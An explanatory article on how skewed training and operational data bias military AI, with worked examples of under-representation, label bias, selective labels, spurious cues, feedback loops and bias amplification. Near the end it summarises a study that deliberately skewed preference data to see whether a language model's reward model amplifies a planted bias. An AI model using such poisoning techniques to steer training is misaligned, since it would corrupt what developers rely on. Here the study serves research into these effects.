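# Biased training data and the "garbage in, garbage out" argument about military AI

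## What does "garbage in, garbage out" claim about military AI?

"Garbage in, garbage out" is an old programmers' saying that means a computer given wrong input returns wrong output. In debates about military artificial intelligence (AI), it has become shorthand for a more specific argument. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. According to this argument, a system trained on skewed examples will be skewed in the same way, and if the system helps to choose targets, that skew could kill people. Diplomats, military officers and researchers have all made some version of this argument, usually under the heading of "bias".

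The saying has military roots, as far as anyone has traced it. The earliest printed use listed in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is in a newspaper article of 10 November 1957 about the US Army's computer programmers. One of them, Specialist William Mellin, explained that a sloppily programmed problem produces an incorrect answer because the machine cannot think for itself. In 1961 a Virginia newspaper applied the phrase to a different fault, the poor information that staff at a Navy supply centre fed into a working machine. The idea is much older. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* notes that Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, was twice asked whether wrong figures would produce right answers.

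Mellin blamed the program, while the Virginia paper blamed the input. Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, makes the two harder to separate, because the data now determine some of the rules a programmer would otherwise write. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives the example of a traditional system in which a programmer might write a rule that anything flying towards the user at more than 300 knots is a potential incoming threat. In a machine-learning system, nobody writes that rule. If enough of the examples marked "incoming threat" show fast objects on that kind of heading, the system will probably mark similar objects as threats too, including some airliners.

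### A classifier for vehicles

A small, real system illustrates the vocabulary. For *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) built a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, for ten types of military vehicle. Its images come from MSTAR, a public collection of radar pictures that two US defence research bodies released in the late 1990s. Each picture has a label that gives the right answer, such as T-72, ZIL-131 or D7, which *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes as a battle tank, a general-purpose truck and a bulldozer.

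Shaya's training data, the examples from which the classifier learns, were 3,671 of these labelled pictures. During training, the program makes a prediction for each picture in a batch and, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes, compares it with the picture's label. The size of the discrepancy is called the loss. The program then adjusts the many numbers inside the network to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Shaya ran through the training pictures thirty times. The resulting network, with its numbers now fixed, is the model.

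To find out whether the model had learned anything general, Shaya tested it on 3,203 more labelled images that were not used in training. Shaya used this test set only once. The model identified 99.1% of the images correctly and got about 29 wrong. Random guessing among the ten types would get 10% right.

That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, and in MSTAR the two are very close. In one common version of the collection, all 299 training images and all 274 test images of the T-72 show the same individual tank from slightly different angles. Shaya also trained and tested the network on pictures with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time. A model can therefore score high on the test and still do badly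 on a new T-72 in a new field.

If the classifier is meant only to find tanks, calling the bulldozer a T-72 is a false positive, because it flags something that is not a target. Calling the T-72 a bulldozer is a false negative, because it misses something it should detect. Which error endangers civilians depends on what the system is looking for. The false positive is the dangerous one in a tank-finder, but software that checks whether civilians are near a planned strike endangers them when it overlooks someone, which is a false negative.

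In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company presented software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, the software produced false positives in the demonstration video, marking a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Nobody can tell from these errors alone whether the training data were at fault. The data may have included too few pedestrians, but a poor camera feed or a badly chosen alarm threshold could also explain the errors.

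### Two meanings of "bias"

People have different worries about biased military AI. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) distinguish a neutral meaning of "bias" from a value-laden one.

In the neutral sense, a biased system is one that is skewed towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. For example, a self-driving car trained on data from London will drive better there than elsewhere. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to drive in London, and engineers sometimes skew a system on purpose so that it performs best at a particular job.

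In the value-laden sense, bias means that a system treats certain groups unfairly, for instance by working worse for women or for one ethnic group. Blanchard and Bruun find that governments mostly mean this kind of bias. Austria, Canada, Germany, Mexico and others have pointed to gender and racial bias in a joint paper on autonomous weapons, and the British Ministry of Defence has named discriminatory outcomes from skewed data sets as a particular concern. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policymakers base their definition of bias on this shared concern.

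Bias in either of the two senses can occur without the other. A detector that misses one model of missile launcher is skewed, but it wrongs no social group. An accurate record can also reflect unfair treatment. Blanchard and Bruun imagine a data set that correctly lists where a military has targeted terrorist cells in the past. If the military watched some communities far more closely than others, it will have found more cells there, and a model trained on the list will learn where the military looked.

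The senses can also coincide. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes a system built on the assumption that using prepaid phone cards is a sign of being an enemy fighter. Migrant workers may also use such cards heavily, so the system would disproportionately misidentify them as fighters. From here on, "bias" alone means a systematic skew in data or in a system's errors, not unfair treatment.

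### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the "garbage in, garbage out" argument about military AI has two premises and two conclusions.

1. Models reproduce the patterns in their training data, including the skewed ones. Testing this takes two questions: how a flaw in the data becomes a flaw in the model, and whether biased data always produce a biased model.
2. Military data are skewed. The question here is a factual one, how and how far they are skewed.
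3. So military AI will be skewed. Known cases of military targeting bear on this, and so do experiments that look for inherited biases in language models used for military advice.
4. So the reviews that states carry out before they field such systems must examine the data. This raises the questions of what current reviews require on bias, and what a review would have to test to find it.

What the argument supports depends on how strongly one reads its first premise. Bruun and Bo cautiously say that a military system may contain bias if its training data over- or under-represent certain ages, dialects, genders or skin colours. Acheson (2025) goes further in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, arguing that AI both replicates and amplifies human bias. The cautious reading supports looking for skew in military AI, but the "will" in the third step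 requires a premise that holds almost without exception.

The last step also has a gap, because inspecting the data is not the only way to find out whether a model is skewed. A reviewer could also test the finished model and count its errors. And if the article in Just Security is right that every system is biased against something or someone in some context, clean data cannot be the whole remedy. Its advice is to restrict each system to settings where its biases are less likely to matter, which requires knowing the setting as well as the data. Bruun and Bo argue that neglected bias could lead to breaches of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and they call for human judgment alongside representative data.

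On 17 November 2020 Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then in charge of intelligence on the US Air Force staff, warned that bad data sets would introduce bias into automated processes. Her example, as Pomerleau reported for the defence outlet C4ISRNET, was a military program built to locate ballistic missiles but trained only on images from North Korea. Such a program might not find other adversaries' missiles.

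O'Brien was asking about an imagined detector, so the example is not evidence that such a system exists or fails. It illustrates the error the argument predicts, a false negative in which the program misses a missile because it looks unlike the North Korean ones. The bias is of the neutral kind, and like the London car's, it might do no harm if the detector were used only on North Korea. Whether the detector would fail elsewhere depends on how much other countries' missiles and launch sites resemble those in the training images, and on whether the model learned to recognise the missile or its surroundings.

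### Training data and operational data

In these warnings, "data" covers both training data and operational data. Kostopoulos (2019), in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that an algorithm needs data for training and then again to make each decision. Operational data are what a finished system receives in use, such as drone video, an intercepted message or an entry in a target database. Mellin's sloppy program corresponds roughly to bad training data, and the Navy's bad input to bad operational data.

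Faults in a model's training data are separate from faults in the data used during operations. In February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Santoro (2026) reports in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* that a preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to outdated targeting data, because an intelligence database had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. Better training examples for a model would not have corrected that entry.

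Operational data can also change a model's performance even when the training data stay the same. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a general-purpose image model, without extra training, on images of military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81% of the vehicles correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, a difference the paper links to video quality.

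A system can also fail when its training data and the data it collects in use are both free of errors but differ from each other, a problem researchers call distribution shift. Holland Michel (2021) writes in *Known Unknowns* that, to perform well, an autonomous system must collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data on which it was developed and tested. A threat-detection tool trained on rural scenes, an example from Blanchard and Bruun, may go wrong in a city even if every rural label was right.

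These faults are easily confused in public discussion. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, says that the US military's AI platforms "are only as good as their inputs" and objects that the inputs overwhelmingly describe enemy forces and neglect the society around them. This objection concerns the data the platforms receive in use, although it sounds like the argument about O'Brien's missile detector. The distinction is not perfectly firm, because operational data can become training data when a system keeps learning from its users' feedback. Blanchard and Bruun note that such a system may take on its users' preferences.

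### Autonomous weapons, decision support and language models

"Military AI" is also a loose label. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into types and argues that a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. Three types matter most for biased data.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, the error leads directly to harm, as Bruun and Bo stress. A decision-support system analyses information and makes recommendations to the people who decide, so its errors do harm only if someone acts on them. This gives some protection, but less when staff are rushed or inclined to accept its recommendations. Decision support is already in wide use. The US military has the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, and Probasco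 (2026) reports in *The Data Is the Target* that Russia, China and Israel are adopting sophisticated systems of their own.

Language models, which learn to predict text from very large amounts of writing, are now part of decision-support systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike in which one program translates a text message, another scores how likely a man is to belong to the enemy army, and a third recognises trucks in drone video. Each program could have been trained on different data with different skews, and the analyst sees only their combined output.

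The types also differ in how thoroughly anyone can check their training data. A reviewer could look through Shaya's 3,671 radar pictures in a day or two. Nobody can read everything a large language model has trained on, and Alblas and colleagues warn that a military that buys a model from an outside supplier may know little about its training data.

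## How does a flaw in the data become a flaw in the model?

Training adjusts a network to lower its average loss on the training data. The training program cannot check whether the labels are correct or whether the pictures resemble the places where soldiers will use the model. So a flaw in the data will usually get into the model if copying it lowers the average loss.

To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the loss as the share of examples that a model gets wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of software that marks school science tests, write this average as a sum over the groups in the data:

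R(f) = sum over groups of (share of the group in the data) × (error on the group)

Here f is the model and R(f) is its average error. A group can be any subset of the examples, such as the speakers of one dialect, the pictures from one district or the trucks of one make. Each group is weighted by the number of examples in it. Unless the developers set other penalties, a mistake that could kill someone counts the same as a harmless one.

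Flaws in the data can affect a model in at least five ways: too few examples of some group, labels that err in one direction, gaps in what gets recorded, cues that match the labels by accident, and feedback from the model's own outputs.

### Too few examples of one group

Suppose developers train a vehicle detector on aerial images, 95% of them from district A and 5% from district B. Training could produce either of two rules.

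| | Error in A (95% of images) | Error in B (5% of images) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Rule 2 | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |

Rule 1's average error on the training data is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, so training selects it even though it gets 40% of B's images wrong. This can happen even if every label in the data is correct. If the military then uses the detector equally in both districts, its average error will be 21%, compared with 5% under rule 2.

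The result depends on B's share of the images, and rule 2 has the lower average once that share exceeds about 8%. Adding images can therefore do harm. If the developers start with a balanced collection and then add thousands of images from A, they can push training from rule 2 to rule 1 without removing any from B.

The example assumes a trade-off between the districts, but there may not be one. A rule that erred on 2% of A and 5% of B would have an average error of about 2.2%, beating both other rules. A large network may well be able to represent such a rule, but training may not find it, partly because B offers fewer examples to learn from and partly because of the order in which the network learns things.

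The usual training method, gradient descent, takes small steps in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. Since the loss is a weighted sum over groups, the direction of each step is too. A group with 5% of the examples therefore has a weight of only 5% in determining how the network changes.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) compare the model that training would reach on all the data with the "stereotypical" model it would reach on the majority alone. They prove that the two models are very close together if the minority adds little enough to the loss. They also prove that, except in small regions around the majority-only models, any step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss. Training therefore tends to approach the stereotypical model first, and then has to learn what is particular to the minority when the steps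 have become tiny.

In one of their tests, on photographs with a minority of about 3%, the numbers in the two networks differed by only about 0.6%. Getting from one to the other still took 469 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 30 for Shaya's whole training run on the radar pictures.

Another test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Bachoc and colleagues cut one class from 5,000 pictures to 50 and left the other nine unchanged. For about the first 60 epochs, a common type of network recognised almost none of the rare class. This did not show in the overall accuracy, because the rare class made up about 0.1% of the pictures. The network took almost four times as long to get 90% of the rare class right as it did to reach 90% overall. With 500 pictures of the class, it took between two and three times as long, and with 4,000 there was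 no delay. On a set of satellite images, about 3% of them bluish, the network needed 45% more training to reach the same accuracy on the bluish ones.

These delays mostly concern accuracy on the training pictures, so they show when a network fits its rare examples, which is not quite the same as recognising new ones. The delay shrinks with larger networks, and longer training can overcome it. But developers who don't know that their data contains a minority have no reason to keep training once the overall score looks good. Bachoc and colleagues concede that this makes a stopping rule based on the minority's accuracy unrealistic.

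### Labels that err in one direction

Adding more examples does not help if their labels are consistently wrong. Suppose software screens two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group have the trait it is meant to detect. The labellers get group A right. In group B they label all 100 correctly, but they also wrongly label 10% of the other 900 as having the trait, which adds 90 people. As a result, 190 people in B, or 19%, are labelled as having the trait, against 10% in A. A model that fits these labels will learn that people in B are nearly twice as likely to have the trait as people in A.

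Testing the model on the same kind of labels will not reveal the flaw, because the model predicts 19% for B and the test labels also show 19%. If the model has learned which people the labellers tend to mark wrongly, the test will count those false positives as correct. A model that classified everyone correctly would score worse, because it would appear to be wrong about 9% of group B. Collecting ten times as many examples from the same labellers would not change the 19%.

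Not all labelling errors have this effect. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, distinguish label noise, which is generic disagreement between the given label and the intended one, from label bias, where the errors are associated with a particular group, annotator or tool. They report that models are fairly robust to noise but sensitive to even modest label bias.

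The effect on the model depends on the pattern of the labelling mistakes. If the labellers mark everyone in B who carries a toolbag, the model can learn to do the same. If they pick the 90 people at random, the model has no such rule to learn, but its scores for B still go up. For a person in B whose features give a true probability of 45%, the errors raise the chance of a positive label to 50.5%, so a system that flags everyone above 50% will now flag that person.

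Withholding people's group from the model may not keep labellers' bias out of it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses the case where labellers shift their scores only according to a person's group. How much of that shift the model learns depends on how well its inputs reveal the group. If a name or an address reveals it, deleting the "group" column does little to remove the bias. The analysis also includes a term for the bias a model would show even if it learned from unbiased labels, so correcting the labels does not guarantee a fair model either.

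Biased labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied models that outline breast tumours on scans. Their data set has two outlines for each tumour, one by expert radiologists and one by an automatic tool that does worse on younger patients. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how much its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines. When they tested a model trained on the experts' outlines against those same experts' outlines, the scores of the best and worst age groups differed by 0.040. When they tested it against the automatic outlines, the gap appeared to be 0.056, or 40% larger. A model trained on the automatic outlines did have a larger gap, 0.066 when tested against the experts' outlines.

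Errors in the test labels can hide a disparity or exaggerate it. They are more likely to hide it when the model and the test share the same errors, as they do whenever developers set aside part of one labelled collection for testing. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that many popular fairness measures treat the test labels as the truth. It adds that papers about these measures often admit that the labels may be biased but rarely measure whether they are.

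In many applications, developers cannot observe the thing they want to predict, so they use a proxy label, which records something easier to observe. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of school grades that stand in for a student's potential. If one group gets higher grades than another with the same potential, a model trained on grades will favour that group.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an algorithm widely used in American health care that was supposed to find patients with high medical needs. Its designers used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. The algorithm favoured white patients, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed. If hospitals spend less on one group than on another at the same level of illness, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate that group's need.

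*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) separates this fault from ordinary mismeasurement, in which the label records the right quantity but less accurately for some groups. Better instruments or more careful staff can fix a mismeasured label, but they cannot fix the cost proxy, which might already record costs exactly.

Criminal justice is a harder case because the proxy is used in both training and testing. Software that predicts reoffending usually learns from arrests, since nobody has a record of all offences. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined how inaccurate the arrest data would have to be to make an assessment of such a tool's racial bias unreliable. On two real data sets, they found that even small biases in the labels could call the assessment into question.

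### What never gets recorded

A record can also mislead because of what it omits, even if every entry is correct. Blanchard and Bruun's hypothetical list of terrorist cells, for example, leaves out cells in communities that the military seldom watched. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) uses policing to distinguish this sampling bias from label bias. Labels are wrong if officers fabricate evidence against one group or ignore evidence against another, but if officers only search one group more often, the sample is skewed even though each label may be right. Whether a model inherits that skew depends on the form the skew takes.

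The problem is hardest to see when a past decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will return for trial, but it can observe this only for the defendants it releases, because those in jail have no chance to flee.

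Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files. The judge talks to them and releases the 60 who seem to have steady family support, which the files do not mention. Six of these fail to return to court, a rate of 10%. Of the 40 who stay in jail, 16 would have failed to return, so the true rate for people with this file is 22%. A model trained on the court's records will predict 10% for all of them. A test on other released defendants will confirm the 10%, since the test data also leaves out people who were jailed. If the court then relies on the model and releases all 100, more than twice as many will fail to return as the model predicted.

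According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), selective labels cause the most trouble in situations like this, where the factors that influenced past decisions also skewed who ended up in the data. A standard statistical correction is to give more weight to the kinds of case that are rarely recorded. If a court released one in twenty defendants of some type, each of those releases would count twenty times. But *Don't Throw it Away!* warns that this makes learning unstable when the chance of being recorded is small, because a few cases then carry very large weights. And if the court never released anyone of that type, there are no cases to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections often fail even when the file records every relevant factor.

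A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the problem in medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing, wildlife conservation and other fields. In each case, somebody had to decide where to look before there was anything to record.

### Cues that match the labels by accident

The best-known story about bad training data is about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. In the usual version, researchers trained it on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it correctly classified all the photographs they had held back for testing. When the Pentagon tried it on new pictures, the results were no better than chance. Eventually someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

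The story is technically plausible. Suppose that the weather matches the label in 95% of the pictures. A rule based only on brightness will then be wrong on 5% of them. A rule based on the tanks themselves might be wrong on 8%, because some tanks are almost completely hidden. Training selects the brightness rule because it makes fewer errors overall, as in the example of the two districts. Here the small group is the few photographs that break the weather pattern. Testing the model on photographs held back from the same collection will not expose the mistake, because they have the same weather pattern.

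A model may also learn an easy cue first, even if it later learns the harder one. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers inverted some images so that inversion partly predicted an image's class. Early in training, the network did very badly on images that went against this pattern, and its accuracy on them rose slowly. The researchers guess that this happened because inversion is easier to recognise than the content of the picture.

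The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects versions dating back to 1992 and finds that they differ in almost every detail. They are set in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The photographs came from satellites, from aircraft or from the ground, and the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood. In some versions the sunny pictures are the ones with tanks. No version leads back to a report, a named researcher or a date. Many of the citations end at a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who themselves called the story a legend. Two years later, a tutorial for chemists used it to illustrate the "golden rule" of garbage in, garbage out.

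The investigation's best candidate for the origin is a question from the audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin stood up and suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say in the email that anyone had confirmed this.

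One conjecture is that the talk concerned a project at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, in which Laveen Kanal and a colleague tried to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. If so, the system seems unlikely to have relied on absolute brightness, because a report on the preliminary work describes a processing step that removes it from the pictures. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army agency funding it to classify the final reports. That secrecy would explain why nobody published a rebuttal.

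Another popular example is a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Researchers deliberately built it badly, to see whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its answers.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the danger is real but that the story exaggerates it. Developers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of their training pictures at random, which breaks any accidental link between brightness and the label. They also tend to start from networks already trained on a million or more varied photographs. As a more realistic measure of the problem, the investigation cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which a car recogniser's score fell from 57% to 36% when it was trained on one public collection of images and tested on another. That is a large drop, but the recogniser had clearly learned something about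 cars. The study predates today's networks, and later work that the investigation cites found smaller drops.

However, randomly brightening the pictures doesn't address cues other than brightness. In Shaya's radar pictures, for example, a network could identify most of the vehicles from the ground around them. The collection therefore contains an accidental cue useful enough for a classifier to learn, though this doesn't prove that the classifier trained on the complete pictures relied on it.

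### Feedback from the model's outputs

Once a model is in use, its outputs can influence which data people collect next. The standard example is software that keeps sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. Suppose districts A and B have the same true rate of incidents, but the records start with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. In each round, the force sends out 100 patrols, and each patrol records one incident wherever it goes. The table shows district A's share of all recorded incidents under three ways of using the records.

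| Where the patrols go | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 60% | 80% | 87% |
| Half to each district | 60% | 55% | 53% |

Under proportional patrolling, the original error never corrects itself, even though every new entry is true. Sending everyone to the top district makes the error grow. Only patrols that ignore the records bring the figures closer to the true 50%, and they do so slowly. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan (2023) reviews published cases and likewise concludes that, in general, loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias.

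A shorter loop arises when developers add a model's own answers to its training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports image-recognition experiments of this kind that began with skewed data, such as a collection with twice as many dogs as any other class. The skew grew less when the model was better calibrated at the outset, meaning that when it gave a class a probability of 70%, it was closer to being right 70% of the time. In some runs where the model supplied half of the labels, the bias fell over time, possibly because the growing data set improved the calibration.

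### When the model's gap is larger than the data's

Loops make a skew grow over several rounds of data collection. It can also grow in a single round of training. Researchers call this bias amplification, and Wang and colleagues measure it as follows:

BiasAmp = (gap between the groups in the model's outputs) − (gap between the groups in the training data)

The two groups are students who are still learning English and fluent students, and the gap is the difference in how often each group gets the top mark. Suppose that human markers give the top mark to 30% of the fluent students and 10% of the learners, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the model gives it to 31% of the fluent students and 8% of the learners, the gap is 23 points and BiasAmp is 3.

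These three points come from particular mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly promotes 3% of the fluent students to the top mark and wrongly demotes 2%, a net gain of one point. Among the learners, it wrongly promotes 1% and wrongly demotes 3%, a net loss of two. Amplification therefore requires the false positives or the false negatives to fall unevenly on the two groups. Wang and colleagues argue that under-representation tends to cause this, because the model learns what a good answer looks like mainly from fluent students.

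The effect was consistent but small. On five test questions, the model widened the gap by 0.7 to 1.6 points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human marks. The model was deliberately trained on only 1% of the available answers to make conditions difficult.

BiasAmp uses the training labels as its baseline, so a biased model can score zero. In the labelling example above, 19% of group B and 10% of group A are labelled positive, and the model predicts the same rates. BiasAmp is zero because the gap between the groups is the same in the labels and the predictions, even though the labellers' mistake created the entire gap.

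Amplification can be far larger when a model has to choose a single label. Suppose that 70% of the trucks in district A are military and 30% of those in district B. The images are so poor that the model can tell only which district a truck is in. It correctly estimates a 70% chance that any given truck in A is military, and a 30% chance in B. If it must give each truck a single label, it will be right most often by calling every truck in A military and every truck in B civilian. The gap between the districts then grows from 40 points to 100, so BiasAmp is 60 points, and every civilian truck in A is mislabeled.

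Giving every truck the more common label gets 70% of them right, and no other available choice of single labels would do better. Assigning the labels at random in a 70/30 ratio would keep the proportions correct but get only 58% right. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even when the labels are almost evenly split, an ideal classifier can predict one label nearly always if the data barely separate the classes.

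Biased labels can cause the same jump. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers a hiring tool trained on the scores of a biased manager who turns down some qualified applicants from one group. If the manager turns down 40% of the group's qualified applicants, most of them still have a positive label, so a model that can recognise the group will still accept the qualified ones. If the manager turns down 60%, most of them have a negative label, and the model that fits the data best rejects the whole group.

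*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves how much picking the most likely label can distort the results. For a well-calibrated model, the distortion is greatest when the inputs carry no information about the answer, and it vanishes when the model is always certain and right. Between these extremes, it can't exceed the average probability that the model assigns to wrong answers. In the truck example, that limit is 42 points, and the share of trucks called military in district A rises by 30. This is consistent with *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, which found that amplification gradually declined during training as the network became more accurate. Acheson's claim that AI both replicates and amplifies human bias is therefore too general, since amplification occurs mostly when a model is still often wrong or unsure.

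Dong and colleagues also found the effect in a commercial product. American campaigns buy voter lists on which a vendor has guessed each person's race, partly from name and address, and recorded only the most likely answer. Many North Carolina voters state their race when they register, so researchers can check the guesses. The vendor's list there labelled 28.2% fewer voters as African-American than had described themselves that way, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people. Poorly calibrated probabilities caused 16.3 percentage points of this, and recording only the most likely label caused the other 11.9.

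Some users of such lists keep only the labels with a probability of at least 80%. This common precaution made the undercount worse, because it leaves out about a third of the voters in North Carolina and shifts the rest further towards the majority. Dong and colleagues recommend keeping the probabilities when the task allows it. When it doesn't, they choose the labels jointly, so that the totals match what the probabilities imply. In North Carolina this removed the 11.9 points that came from recording the most likely label, but not the 16.3 points that came from the poor probabilities. Accuracy on individual voters fell only from 84.4% to 84.1%.

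## Does biased data always produce a biased model?

Biased data do not always produce a biased model, although they are a common cause of one. Experiments that change only the training data have shown that biased data can make a model biased. Whether a model inherits a bias depends on the kind of bias and on what the model learns to predict. Discrimination in the data can even make a model favour the group that suffered it. A model can also be biased when nobody can find anything wrong with its data.

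### Experiments that change the data

A rival explanation for biased software is that biased engineers write it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this explanation against biased data. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's maths scores from the details on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, and the rest were freelancers. Each program then predicted the scores of 20,000 new people, for 8.2 million predictions in all. Everyone in the data had taken a standardised test, so the researchers could compare the predictions with real scores.

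The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed sample of test-takers | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Skewed sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Skewed sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting skewed samples |

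Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. Engineers received their samples at random, so the result can't be explained by careful engineers choosing better data. About a third of the representative sample's benefit was indirect, because the engineers who had it worked longer on their programs. They also responded more strongly to performance rewards, which the researchers varied at random within each group.

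The other remedies helped less. The reminder improved accuracy, but mainly by making the errors less scattered rather than less biased. The guide helped the engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs.

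This is strong evidence about one flaw, a skewed sample with correct labels. It is weaker evidence about how much a professional team could correct with months to work, and the researchers caution that many of the results may be specific to their setting.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays, using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images showed women. Every training set had 48,568 images, and the men's and women's images included the same number of cases of each disease, so only the mix of the sexes changed. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections of images.

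Each network's score was its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen image with the disease as more suspicious than one without it. Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women, and the reverse was also true. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training images, the average score for that sex across the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set. The gap between training on one sex and training on the other also appeared with two other types of network and on a second collection of X-rays.

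The X-ray network trained on equal numbers of men and women did no detectably worse on men than one trained on men alone, even though it had seen half as many men. The imagined vehicle detector could improve in one district only by getting worse in the other. The X-ray networks faced no such trade-off, so the skew in their data harmed one group without helping the other.

A much smaller skew can be enough to bias a language model. Developers usually finish training a chatbot by having people compare pairs of its answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied what happens when the comparisons are skewed. Their main test case was a harmless bias toward using the word "AI" in answers where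 it wasn't needed.

In the most skewed collection, only the preferred answer contained the word "AI" in 41% of the comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the share containing "AI" rose from 20% to 60%. The researchers then made mixed collections in which 0%, 3% or 5% of the comparisons were skewed. Amplification appeared only at 5%, where it was about as strong as with the original collection. So the bias in the model was not proportional to the bias in the data. With only three shares tested, the threshold could lie anywhere between 3% and 5%, and other biases may have different thresholds.

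The people and programs that compared the answers preferred those containing the word "AI" because the researchers had deliberately made them better in other ways, not because of the word itself. But a comparison records only which answer won, not why. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good, the bias didn't grow, although the preferred answer still contained the word in about 8% of comparisons. A bias can therefore be present in the data without growing if it isn't correlated with something the training rewards. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether bias and quality are linked in this way in ordinary training.

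### Audits of face recognition

Outside experiments, researchers usually have to infer the cause of a model's bias from the finished product. The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Microsoft then quickly and dramatically improved its program's results for Black women by balancing its data. This suggests that unbalanced data largely caused the gap, although Microsoft may have changed other things in the new version too.

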